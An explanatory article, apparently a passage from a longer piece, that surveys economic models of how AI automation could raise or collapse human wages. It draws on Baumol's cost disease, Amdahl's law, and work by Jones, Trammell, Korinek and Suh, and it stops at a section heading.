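# Baumol bottlenecks and human wages as AI automates more work

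## Why work that only people can do might pay more and more

Some economists expect wages to rise as artificial intelligence (AI) makes most work cheap, because the tasks that only people can do will become the scarce part of production. Others reply that AI will eventually do those tasks too, and that the extra pay will then stop.

The case for rising wages draws on two ideas from the 1960s. Baumol's cost disease is the tendency for work to become more expensive when its productivity stays flat while productivity grows elsewhere. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, is the limit on how much faster a whole process can get when only part of it speeds up. People often treat the two as one idea, but neither on its own shows that AI would make workers richer.

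### Baumol's horn players

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen identified the cost disease in a mid-1960s study of the performing arts, as Gray (2018) recounts in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*. Baumol (1967) then generalized the argument in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*. He split the economy into activities where output per hour keeps growing, such as manufacturing, and activities where it hardly grows. Someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours of labor went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting them. In teaching or live music, the hours are more or less the product. A half-hour piece for horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences would not welcome an attempt to reduce it.

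The model has two sectors and one input, labor. An hour of work yields a fixed amount *a* in the stagnant sector and *b*·e^(*rt*) in the progressive one, where *r* is the growth rate of productivity and *t* is time. If wages are the same in both sectors, the stagnant product costs (*b*/*a*)·e^(*rt*) times as much as the progressive one, and this ratio rises without limit. With *r* at 2 percent a year, a concert that always takes the same amount of labor doubles in price relative to factory goods about every 35 years.

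The horn player's pay rises because she could do something else. If factory wages double and orchestra wages do not, fewer people take up the horn, and an orchestra that wants to keep playing has to pay something close to factory wages. Baumol allowed that pay in one line of work can lag for a while, but not indefinitely unless the work is dying out. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, applies the same reasoning to new technology. Workers in jobs without productivity gains still get raises, because their employers compete for workers with employers in jobs that have those gains.

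Baumol's argument applies less directly to AI than it seems to. In his model, musicians' pay rises because the progressive sector keeps hiring and competes for workers. A factory run entirely by machines doesn't hire, so if AI takes over an activity completely, the upward pressure on wages has to come from greater demand for the work people still do. Baumol did not count on that demand. Where customers could do without the stagnant sector's product, he expected them to buy less and less of it, as had already happened with handmade furniture and stately houses. If they insisted on the old proportions between the two sectors' products, nearly the whole workforce would end up in the stagnant sector and growth would fall toward zero.

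That last result is less grim than it sounds. Coey (2025) considers an economy that makes only houses and computer code, in which only coding gets more productive. Measured growth falls to zero because code becomes so cheap that it makes up only a tiny share of spending, yet households end up with more of both goods.

### Amdahl's ceiling

The computer architect Gene Amdahl wanted to know how much a program gains from extra processors when some of its steps cannot use them. If a fraction *p* of the job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

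1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If machines do 90 percent of a job (*p* = 0.9) ten times faster, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster. If they do that part a hundred times faster, the whole job goes 9.2 times faster. Even if they did it instantly, the term *p*/*s* would fall to zero and output would rise tenfold at most.

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work, and machines take over 90 of those hours at no cost. Each unit then needs only ten human hours, so 100 hours of work produce ten units instead of one. Because the machines cost nothing, employers competing for workers bid wages up to the full value of the ten units, and an hour of work earns ten times what it did before.

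This assumes the freed workers can do the remaining job. If they cannot, output stays at one unit because only ten suitable hours of work are available. The people who work those hours receive the unit's entire value, so their hourly pay still rises tenfold. Everyone else earns whatever other work pays.

The claim that human wages will rise can mean higher wages for workers in general, which requires that people can move into the bottleneck jobs, or a windfall for the people already in those jobs. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, use the histories of accounting and inventory clerks to argue that the outcome depends on which tasks machines take. When automation removes an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise and less expert workers leave the occupation. The harder the remaining work is to learn, the more the wage gains go to people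 who can already do it.

Baumol's argument is about relative costs, and Amdahl's is about a ceiling on output. They imply higher wages for human work only if machine output cannot replace the human task and machines are so abundant that a shortage of people, rather than machines, limits production.

### Complements and plentiful machines

Economists measure how easily one thing can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which people use two things when their relative price changes by one percent. Two things are gross substitutes if σ is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1. Butter and margarine are substitutes, so if margarine halves in price, many shoppers switch to it and total spending on margarine rises. Tires and cars are complements. If tires halve in price, each car still needs only four, so total spending on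 tires falls. When one of two complements becomes cheaper, it takes a smaller share of the budget.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017 working paper; published as a book chapter in 2019) applied Baumol's idea to AI by treating automation as the cause of uneven productivity growth. In its model, output combines many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution σ below one. Capital here means anything people can build, accumulate and use in production, including robots and computing power. It does a fraction Φ of the tasks, and people do the rest. The human tasks are the "weak links", or bottlenecks, because output requires them and they limit the total however cheap the other tasks become. Growth is constrained, in the chapter's words, by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

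The same production function shows how special the tenfold figure is. With unlimited machines, output relative to an economy that has none is

(1/(1 − Φ))^(1/(1 − σ)).

At Φ = 0.9 this equals ten when σ is zero, the case of fixed proportions that Amdahl's law describes. At σ = 0.5 it equals a hundred, because abundant output from the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage in the others. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling. Wages rise by the same factor as output in these examples, because machines in unlimited supply earn no income.

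The supply of real machines is limited. Aghion and colleagues note that automating another task raises output only if each automated task already has more capital behind it than each human task has labor. In their model, one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labor. So when 90% of tasks are automated (Φ = 0.9), automating another raises output only if the machines can do more than nine times the work of the entire labor force. Below that level, machines are the scarce input, and displaced workers crowd into the few tasks left to them.

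Automation and investment have opposite effects on the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Automating another task shifts income to the owners of capital. Adding capital makes automated output cheaper, which shifts income back to workers when tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ below one). In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, yet the labor share settles at about two thirds. This holds only if automation is slow enough relative to investment; otherwise, capital's share can go to 100 percent.

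The labor share and wages can move in opposite directions, so a forecast that the labor share will collapse does not imply that wages will fall. Pay per hour is the labor share times output per hour. If output per hour rises tenfold while the labor share drops from 60 percent to 30, pay rises fivefold.

All of this assumes that σ is below one and stays there. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the same assumption before turning to measurement, and shows that total output then stays finite even if output in some tasks is infinite. But invention can change how well one thing replaces another. Coey points out that Baumol's standard example of the cost disease was a string quartet, and that recordings have since become a pretty good substitute for hearing one live. Baumol conceded in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance.

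### The wage argument in 2026

Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) uses weak links mainly to explain why AI will speed up growth only gradually. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which hypothesis to test. Jones extended the idea to wages in one line of a May 2026 talk with the same title, saying that weak links are the source of scarcity and so earn high returns.

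Jones's example is radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but today there are more of them, and they earn more. Jones argues that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's complementary tasks, so automating even 75 percent of a job can raise its wage. When AI automates every task in a job, the wage falls, and his example of this is Uber drivers. Radiology shows that the mechanism can work in one occupation, but not what happens to pay when AI is also automating work in neighboring occupations.

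How much extra income there would be to share is a separate question. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, and Jones estimates that an infinite amount of it would make the country only 2 percent richer. Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published the essay, reports an illustrative calculation from it on his blog Conversable Economist. In that calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which is half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. An elasticity of substitution of 0.2 gives that result if nobody changes jobs. Amdahl's law would allow output to double, but this requires the displaced cognitive workers to take up the other half of the work.

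*How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, by Benjamin Jones (2026), who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, gives the fullest plain statement of the wage argument. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm gate, where combine harvesters do the work. A pound of corn chips costs about $4, and most of the difference pays for trucking, processing, packaging and shelf-stacking, which still take a lot of labor. On this reasoning, workers should hope that AI is far better than they are at whatever it takes over. Suppose a machine did the 90 hours of work in the earlier example for the price of 85 hours of labor. The product would cost 95 instead of 100, the machine's owner would collect almost nine tenths of the revenue, and the workers who used to do those 90 hours would be looking for jobs in an economy that was barely richer.

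Computers offer some evidence that very cheap machines take only a small share of national income. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Charles Jones (2025) observed that spending on computers had fallen from 3 percent of US output to 2 percent over 25 years, even as they spread everywhere, because prices fell faster than quantities rose. He took this as a reason to doubt that labor's share must go to zero. This evidence is narrow, though, since he also noted that capital's overall share had risen a little and labor's had slipped.

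### The last task

The objection extends the Uber driver's case to everyone. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital and labor are perfect substitutes within a task, so an employer uses whichever is cheaper. If a machine can do a worker's task, the worker therefore earns at most what the machine costs for the same output, and that cost keeps falling as machines improve. This limit doesn't apply to tasks that only people can do, but at full automation, when Φ = 1, no such tasks remain. The scarcity premium, the amount by which a wage exceeds the cost of the capital that could do the same work, is then gone. Rinehart mentions a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse at that point.

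Wages could rise until full automation and then collapse without warning. With fixed proportions and plentiful machines, wages are ten times their old level when machines do 90 percent of tasks, a hundred times at 99 percent and a thousand times at 99.9 percent. At 100 percent, no human work is left to be paid. Benjamin Jones accepts that workers would then receive a "vanishingly small share" of income. He thinks full automation is far off, but that if it came, governments would have to decide how to share out what the machines produce. That decision, rather than wages, would then determine whether people ended up in a utopia or a dystopia.

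Bottlenecks don't have to be human, either. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that weak links will continue to limit growth after 2030 but will mostly be things like energy. On this view, dementia care or sports might resist automation, but industrial expansion doesn't need them. If energy is the bottleneck, the high returns to scarcity would go to whoever owns the power plants. The argument for rising wages holds only while output depends on some task that people can do and machines can't.

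## Trammell and Korinek on why high wages invite full automation

The case for rising wages assumes that technology sets the boundary between human and machine work. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, add that wages can also move this boundary. The more people are paid for tasks that machines can't do, the more an employer gains from a machine that can do them.

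Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia, wrote the paper as a review that puts many other economists' models into one notation. It began in 2021 as *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued a new version in October 2023 and a much shorter revision in September 2025, and a journal published the review in 2026. The 2025 revision gives their more recent position, but the 2023 version presents more of the models in full.

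The institute paper and the 2023 version both mention Baumol in a footnote on the "Baumol condition": when inputs are poor substitutes, growth converges to the rate of the slowest-growing input, and that input's share of income goes to 100 percent. If AI only made existing machines more productive, labor would be the slow input and would end up with nearly all income. But Trammell and Korinek noted in 2023 that labor's share had been falling for decades, especially in the industries that automated most. They therefore concentrate on models in which AI also changes how well machines can replace people. The 2025 revision never mentions Baumol and refers only to bottlenecks.

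### Automation as a gain in labor's productivity

The review's task model is a version of the one by Aghion and colleagues. With K for capital and L for labor, output is

Y = [(A·K)^((σ − 1)/σ) + (B·L)^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where A = Φ^(1/(σ − 1)) and B = (1 − Φ)^(1/(σ − 1)).

A multiplies capital and B multiplies labor, so doubling B has the same effect as doubling the number of workers. When σ is below one, automation raises B and lowers A, even though it lets capital do more, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks while capital spreads over more of them. At σ = 0.5, each halving of the human-only share of tasks quadruples B. Going from half of all tasks automated to three quarters raises B from 4 to 16 and cuts A from 4 to about 1.8.

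This formalizes the bottleneck argument. When capital is plentiful, labor limits output and the wage approaches B, so wages quadruple along with B. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, B grows by about 4 percent a year.

Trammell and Korinek suggested in 2023 that economists could interpret the whole history of rising labor productivity as the result of gradual automation. Labor productivity in the developed world has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. At σ = 0.5, this would correspond to automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and AI would continue the trend. Kausik (2026) offers some support for the near term, estimating that further automation should still raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries while lowering labor's share of income.

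The multipliers apply only while there are enough machines to do the automated tasks. If automation outpaces investment, wages can fall even while humans still do some tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines this case in detail.

### When a machine worker pays for itself

The task model doesn't explain why Φ rises, so the 2025 revision adds a second model, inspired by the economists Robin Hanson and Hiroaki Sasaki. In this model, people already know how to build a machine that can do everything a worker does, but it is very expensive. One unit of capital used this way replaces θ workers, so a machine worker takes 1/θ units of capital. Capital can instead be used as ordinary equipment, which makes workers more productive. Equipment earns a share α of income, and labor earns the rest.

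At first all capital goes into equipment. A unit of it earns α·Y/K and a worker earns (1 − α)·Y/L. As the economy grows, the return on equipment stays constant while wages keep rising. A machine worker becomes worth building when it saves more in wages than its capital would earn as equipment, which happens once

K/L > (1/θ)·α/(1 − α).

If θ = 0.01, a machine worker requires 100 units of capital. With α = 1/3, the threshold is then 100 × 0.5, or 50 units of capital per worker. At that point a worker earns 100 times as much as a unit of capital, so an employer pays the same for a person as for a machine.

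An economy that starts with 10 units of capital per worker and adds 2 percent a year would reach the threshold in about 81 years. If machine workers cost half as much (θ = 0.02), the threshold would be 25 and the wait about 46 years. The economy would reach the threshold even if the machines never got cheaper. Trammell and Korinek conclude that as long as people can build machines that do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable.

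Trammell and Korinek trace the general idea that high wages encourage automation back to at least John Habakkuk's 1962 book on American and British technology in the nineteenth century. They credit Hanson and Sasaki with later applying it to machines that can do every task.

The argument depends on the machine's cost staying fixed while wages rise. If making the machines requires irreplaceable human work, their cost rises with wages, and the wage threshold for automation may keep rising too. The 2023 version covers a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which robots can do any job but are worse than people at making robots. Robots take over part of their own production only if, given abundant capital, one robot's work there yields more than one robot's worth of output. Otherwise people remain necessary for making robots, and workers as a group keep a positive share of income. The argument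 also would not apply where customers insist on a human provider.

In data up to 2025, Trammell and Korinek see little sign of the change. Capital and labor were still complements, growth was not rising, and any increase in capital's share was modest. This is weak reassurance, because in the threshold model nobody builds machine workers until they are profitable.

### What happens to pay after the threshold

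By the review's formula, the wage just after the threshold equals the wage just before it. Capital accumulation then stops raising wages, because new capital goes partly into additional workers instead of all going into equipment for the existing ones. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, compares this to population growth. Under constant returns to scale, doubling both workers and equipment doubles output and leaves pay per worker unchanged.

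People often ask why anyone would hire them at a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell replies that electricity would then be expensive, because a kilowatt-hour would produce a lot of valuable goods. The machine's cost still limits the wage, but that cost includes what its inputs could earn elsewhere, which is how Restrepo (2025) defines the limit.

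Whether wages then stagnate or take off depends on how closely machines resemble people. The measure that matters here is the elasticity between capital and labor as a whole, which is separate from the elasticity across tasks. Above 1, output no longer requires people, but until it becomes infinite, machines still complement them a little. One of Trammell's examples has an elasticity of 2:

Y = (√(A·K) + √(B·L))².

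If B and L are both 1 and machines supply 81 units of effective capital (A·K), output is 100, the wage is 10 and labor's share is 10 percent. With 9,801 units, output is 10,000 and the wage rises tenfold to 100, but labor's share falls to 1 percent. If machines and labor are perfect substitutes, output is A·K + B·L, and the wage stays at 1 however many machines there are. Theory doesn't determine the level of the stagnant wage, and the review criticizes a calibration by Korinek and Suh on that basis.

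Trammell and Korinek mention horses and sailboats as a reason not to assume the worst. Total spending on both has not approached zero, even though engines took over most of what they once did. This is only mildly reassuring, since the number of horses could shrink along with the demand for them.

Wages can also fall under constant returns, even when the overall elasticity is finite. Suppose one sector uses only robots and another uses people with equipment. Investors put money into equipment only if it earns as much as robots do, so when robots improve, some capital moves from equipment to the robot-only sector. If equipment's share in the human sector is one third, a fourfold rise in robot productivity cuts equipment per worker to an eighth and halves the wage. Workers avoid a pay cut only if their own productivity grows at least half as fast as that of robots.

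The threshold model has a similar result. With α at one third, wages fall if the productivity of machine workers grows more than three times as fast as general productivity. Trammell thinks economists tend to overlook this movement of capital. In the discussion under his post, he gave it as a reason for being more pessimistic about wages than another commenter was.

Some workers can also lose even when average wages rise. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants, who leave wages unchanged in the long run if they have the same mix of skills as the native population. If the mix differs, natives as a group gain, but those in the occupations where immigrants are relatively most skilled may lose. If robots complement only one kind of worker, and others can't acquire the necessary skills, most people could miss out on a rise in total pay.

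### Can new tasks keep people ahead?

Technology has always created work as well as removing it. Web development, for example, did not exist a century ago. If new human tasks appeared as fast as machines took over old ones, Φ would never reach 1.

In the simplest task model, adding new tasks doesn't raise wages. With σ below one, more essential tasks spread workers more thinly and lower output. New tasks do raise wages in Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, where new tasks replace old ones and people are more productive at the new ones. If automation and task creation keep pace, the automated share of tasks stays constant and wages grow with productivity in the new tasks.

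In the model, task creation can also keep pace with automation. If automation gets too far ahead, there isn't enough capital to use all the machines already invented, so inventing more is no longer profitable and researchers turn to creating tasks. But with enough saving, or if automating tasks becomes easy enough relative to creating them, machines can still take over nearly all tasks.

Trammell and Korinek argued in 2025 that people have a finite set of cognitive and physical capabilities. Once machines can replicate them all, they can do any new task that a person could do. Korinek and Suh make the same point by dividing work into very small, unchanging steps. Writing prompts for AI systems is a new job, for example, but it consists of old steps such as defining a goal, reading a result and deciding whether to try again.

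This is a strong reply to the claim that new tasks will protect wages forever. But it works only if machines can combine capabilities as well as people do, not just match each capability separately. Korinek and Suh partly allow for this, since they count keeping track of the overall plan as part of a teacher's work.

The finite-capabilities argument implies nothing about when full automation will happen. Trammell and Korinek warn that forecasters who measure how fast machines are taking over today's listed tasks may badly underestimate how long full automation will take, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing.

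### Scarce land, energy and minerals

Constant returns to scale require that every input can double, but the supply of land is fixed. If machines multiply while natural resources stay fixed, each worker and machine has fewer resources to work with. This pushes wages down even if capital accumulation would otherwise raise them.

The 2025 revision assumes that resources earn a fixed share of income. The current share is below 5 percent and not rising appreciably. A share that small barely restrains growth, since even at 5 percent, full automation would raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

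Wages are more sensitive. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and progress improves only capital, wages fall toward zero. If progress improves labor just as much, wages stagnate. With imperfect substitutes and progress that improves only capital, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1 divided by the resource share. That limit is 20 for a share of 5 percent and 10 for a share of 10 percent. Today's elasticity is no higher than 1, far below 20. At the current share, resources would therefore hold wages down only if machines became very close substitutes for workers, which is what many AI developers are trying to build.

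Growth can speed up while wages fall. The 2023 version of the review describes a model by Hanson in which, with roughly realistic numbers, annual growth jumps from 4.3 percent to 45 percent once robots become cheap enough to replace workers. In the review's simplified version of the model, wages fall to zero if progress improves both robots and equipment, and stagnate if it improves only equipment.

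If nothing can make up for a shortage of resources, resource owners would eventually receive almost all income, and wages would again go to zero. Trammell and Korinek think such a shortage is unlikely soon, partly because humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. They also acknowledge that resource owners' share of income may have stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently.

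Korinek and Suh also add fixed resources, such as minerals, to their model. They find that a shortage of these resources can slow growth and worsen the outlook for wages, until the economy stagnates and wages collapse.

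## Korinek and Suh on when wages rise, fall or recover

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh let machines take over tasks gradually, whereas in Trammell and Korinek's threshold model, machines that can do all work exist from the start and only have to become worth their price. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can do. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages before AGI depend on how fast machines take over tasks and how fast people build the machines.

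### Tasks ranked by computing power

Korinek and Suh rank the small steps that make up human work by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. This ranking can differ a lot from how hard people find the steps. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little computing power, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal.

At any moment, machines can do every task up to some point in the ranking, called the frontier, and Φ is the share of tasks below it. The frontier rises exponentially, as computing power has for decades. But Φ may rise unevenly, because many tasks may lie just ahead of the frontier at one time and few at another.

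In the bounded version of the model, there is a hardest human task because the brain's computing power is finite, and full automation arrives when the frontier passes that task. In the unbounded version there are always harder tasks, so Φ approaches 1 without reaching it. The unbounded version can also describe a society that chooses never to automate certain work, which is easier to defend because it doesn't require people to have unlimited abilities.

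### Why wages peak before full automation

Labor is scarce only while

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ),

which is also Aghion and colleagues' condition for further automation to raise output. While it holds, people do only the tasks that machines can't, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. Once the condition fails, the human tasks can't usefully absorb everyone. Some people go back to work that machines can also do, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital. The elasticity σ doesn't appear in the condition, so the premium disappears at the same point however badly one task substitutes for another.

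Suppose σ is 0.5, and productivity (A) and the number of workers (L) are both 1. While labor is scarce, output and the wage are

Y = 1/(Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²) and w = Y²(1 − Φ)².

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 10 units of capital | Wage with 100 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

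With 10 units of capital, the wage peaks when machines do about 70 percent of tasks. Raising that share to 90 percent increases output from 7.2 to 11.0 but cuts the wage by three quarters. When the share is 10/11 (about 91 percent) or higher, the wage is 1, even though people are still indispensable for up to 9 percent of tasks.

Automating a task has two effects on pay. It raises output by putting plentiful capital where scarce labor used to be, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes pay down. At 50 percent automation, each automated task has 20 units of capital and each human task has 2 units of labor, so automating another task raises output a lot. At 90 percent the figures are 11 and 10, so automating another adds little output but still crowds workers into fewer tasks.

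More capital makes the peak higher and later. With 100 units, the wage rises to about 30, then falls by nearly as much before machines can do 99 percent of tasks. Stronger complementarity has a similar effect. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with σ at 0.2 and 10 units of capital, wages rise until machines do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. Rapidly rising wages are therefore weak evidence that the premium will last.

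### The race between automation and investment

The example holds capital fixed, but automation raises the return on capital and so encourages people to build more of it. Korinek and Suh show that the actual path of wages must lie between those of two extreme cases, one where nobody adds capital and one where people instantly build as much as is worth having.

In their calibration, machines already do 61 percent of tasks, there are 4.6 units of capital per worker, and workers receive 66 percent of income. These values imply a starting wage of about 1.4. With instant investment, the wage would be about 14 at 90 percent automation and about 1,100 at 99 percent, but it would still drop to 0.5 at full automation, however much people saved. With no new investment, wages would start falling at once, because they peak at 58 percent automation when there are 4.6 units of capital per worker.

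In the unbounded version, the human-only share of tasks shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and labor stays scarce in the long run only if that share shrinks more slowly than capital grows. When machines do nearly everything, capital produces output equal to 50 percent of its stock each year. Subtracting 10 percentage points for wear and 4 for people's impatience leaves 36 percent. People's preference for steady consumption halves this, so capital grows by 18 percent a year.

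| Yearly shrinkage of the human-only share | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall to 0.5 |

At automation rates up to 9 percent, capital is plentiful but tasks to use it on are scarce, so faster automation raises wage growth. Between 9 and 18 percent, capital is scarce and faster automation slows wage growth. Wages then grow more slowly than output, so labor's share goes to zero. The paper's formal statement of this result has the share going to one, but its proof implies zero. Above 18 percent, wages collapse even though some tasks always remain that only people can do.

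The limits depend heavily on how productive machines are. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output a year instead of 0.5, the limits would be 4 and 8 percent.

In the abstract of their March 2024 paper, Korinek and Suh say that lasting wage growth depends on a thick enough "tail" of very difficult tasks. In the abstract published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they say it depends on slow enough automation. These conditions are the same in their model, because with a thicker tail, each advance in computing automates a smaller share of the remaining work.

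Two 2026 papers examine what drives the race. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* examines when an economy of machines generates enough saving to fund the investment needed for further automation. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines become more productive as data accumulates. When tasks are complements, the economy shifts toward tasks with little data, including those that people do, and long-run wages stagnate. Complementarity therefore holds wages back in this model, although it protects them in the bottleneck argument.

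### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths from the same starting point. The business-as-usual path continues the historical trend, with machines taking over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages grow almost as fast.

Two paths end in full automation, one after 20 years and the other after 5, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the 20-year path, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do the last task. The share of tasks only humans can do falls in a straight line, so its yearly percentage decline grows from 5 percent at the start to 10 percent at the halfway point and 20 percent with five years to go. In the 5-year path, wages collapse after about three years.

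In the fourth path, machines quickly take over much of all work, as might happen if AI automated most office jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse because few tasks are suddenly left for humans and there is not yet much capital. As investment catches up, labor becomes scarce again around year 9 and wages start to grow. This is the most hopeful of the three fast paths for workers, though it would still mean years of low pay.

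In the collapse, wages fall from about 1.4 to 0.5, or by nearly two thirds. Workers still have jobs, and each earns as much as a unit of capital. Output in the two full-automation paths eventually grows by 18 percent a year, and almost all of it goes to the owners of capital. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* lists Korinek and Suh's paper among the benchmarks for its most extreme scenario for 2030.

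A burst of automation can also depress wages because capital is specialized. Computer chips built for AI can't do the work of trucks or tractors, so when AI suddenly becomes able to do a set of tasks, there may be too few chips to do them all. People keep doing some of those tasks, and their pay falls as more chips become available. Once chips do all of those tasks, additional chips complement the remaining human work and wages rise again.

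Average wages hide differences between workers. If people differ in the hardest task they can do, those who can do only automated tasks earn just what capital earns. In the unbounded version, a shrinking group of the most skilled workers can earn more and more while almost everyone else earns only that minimum.

### Growth from the floor

Wages can also recover after full automation, because the wage floor equals A, the economy's general productivity, and research can raise A. For wages to get from 0.5 back to 1.4, productivity would have to rise 2.8-fold, which would take about 52 years at 2 percent annual growth but only 11 years at 10 percent. In Korinek and Suh's model, if machines automate enough research as well as production, growth keeps accelerating and raises wages.

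In Korinek and Suh's simulation, output heads toward infinity shortly after year 10, so the model clearly omits some limits. The formal result also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between production tasks, which makes human work less of a bottleneck than in the rest of the paper. They expect fixed resources to eventually constrain both production and research. In a version of the business-as-usual path, which has no automated research, they add a fixed resource that earns 10 percent of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25.

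### How low is the floor?

The fall to 0.5 depends on the assumption that one unit of capital can replace exactly one worker at any automated task. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek object that economic data can't confirm this. People today mostly do tasks that machines can't, so the data measure how much people contribute at those tasks, but not how many machines it would take to replace them.

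The objection is that labor's contribution to the production function has a weight and a productivity level, and economists observe only the two in combination. When σ is 0.5, doubling both leaves today's output and wages unchanged but raises the wage floor after full automation from 0.5 to 2, which is above the starting wage of 1.4. Halving both lowers the floor to about 0.13. The same data are therefore consistent with a pay rise, a large pay cut or near-destitution. Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the criticism applies to his own calibration. The review still describes the initial rise in wages as robust, but it describes the later fall as a possibility that depends on how the transition unfolds.

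Estimates of how close today's economies are to the peak have a similar weakness. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that under competition and constant returns to scale, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that labor's falling share accounted for about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that all twelve countries in their data are still on the rising side of the peak. Korinek and Suh's calibrated economy, by contrast, would be just past the peak without new investment. But Autor and Kausik's formula includes the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so their estimate depends on whether capital is counted in dollars or thousands of dollars, and changing the unit could even reverse its sign.

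### Jobs that people keep for people

People might reserve some work for humans even if machines could do everything. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, introduced the term "nostalgic jobs" for work such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers, which may stay human long after machines can do it as well or better. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on the share of tasks that society actually hands over to machines, so labor can stay scarce if enough tasks remain with people.

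How much capital this requires depends on the share of tasks reserved for people. If people keep 10 percent of tasks, labor is scarce once there are more than 9 units of capital per worker, and if they keep 1 percent, it takes more than 99. The smaller share keeps wages at their floor for longer but eventually raises them much higher, to about 1,100 in the paper's calibration, compared with about 14 for the larger share. These figures assume that output requires the reserved tasks. Soccer would not create that kind of scarcity if spectators were just as happy watching robots play.

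Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, lists eight reasons why demand for human work might outlast AGI. Four would mainly delay automation. Machines take time to build and adopt, and they need practice to learn know-how that nobody has written down. Some customers will distrust them, and the law reserves some positions, such as judge or company officer, for natural persons. Korinek expects some doctors and lawyers to become a "human veneer", passing on an AI system's advice and knowing that their own judgment would often make it worse.

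The other four reasons come from what people value:

- **Human connection:** A patient may want a therapist who has felt pain, and parents may want a person to look after their children.
- **Human identity:** Part of the appeal of sports and ballet is seeing what a fellow human can do.
- **Religion:** Many believers think that only a person can perform certain rites.
- **Oversight of AI:** People may have to remain the final judges of whether AI systems act in line with human values.

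Korinek thinks many of these niches will also shrink. As AI therapists improve, patients who insist on a human will give up more quality. Korinek and Suh add that a robot priest might become hard to tell from a human one, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes. And if AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones, leaving cases to humans might become hard to justify. Trammell and Korinek conclude that economic theory can't predict what workers in these services will earn.

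### Slowing automation to raise wages

A government could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh calculate which constant rate of automation makes wages grow fastest in the long run. In their calibration, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by 9 percent a year at that rate.

In the 20-year path, such a limit would make no difference until about year 14, because automation would not reach the limit before then. After that, wages would keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The limit would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would give up almost 100 percent of the output that full automation would have made possible.

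Korinek would rather give workers a small part of the extra output from AGI than hold automation back. If holding it back left the economy with less than 5 percent of its potential output, a transfer of 5 percent of that potential would be worth more than everything the slower economy produced. Workers receiving transfers would depend on the government to keep paying them, and Korinek acknowledges that the politics could be difficult.

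## How long the bottleneck might last and what people would earn after it

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on how fast machines take over human tasks, but the speed is an assumption. Jones and Tonetti try to measure that speed for the United States since 1950 and then project it forward.

### Seventy years of automation

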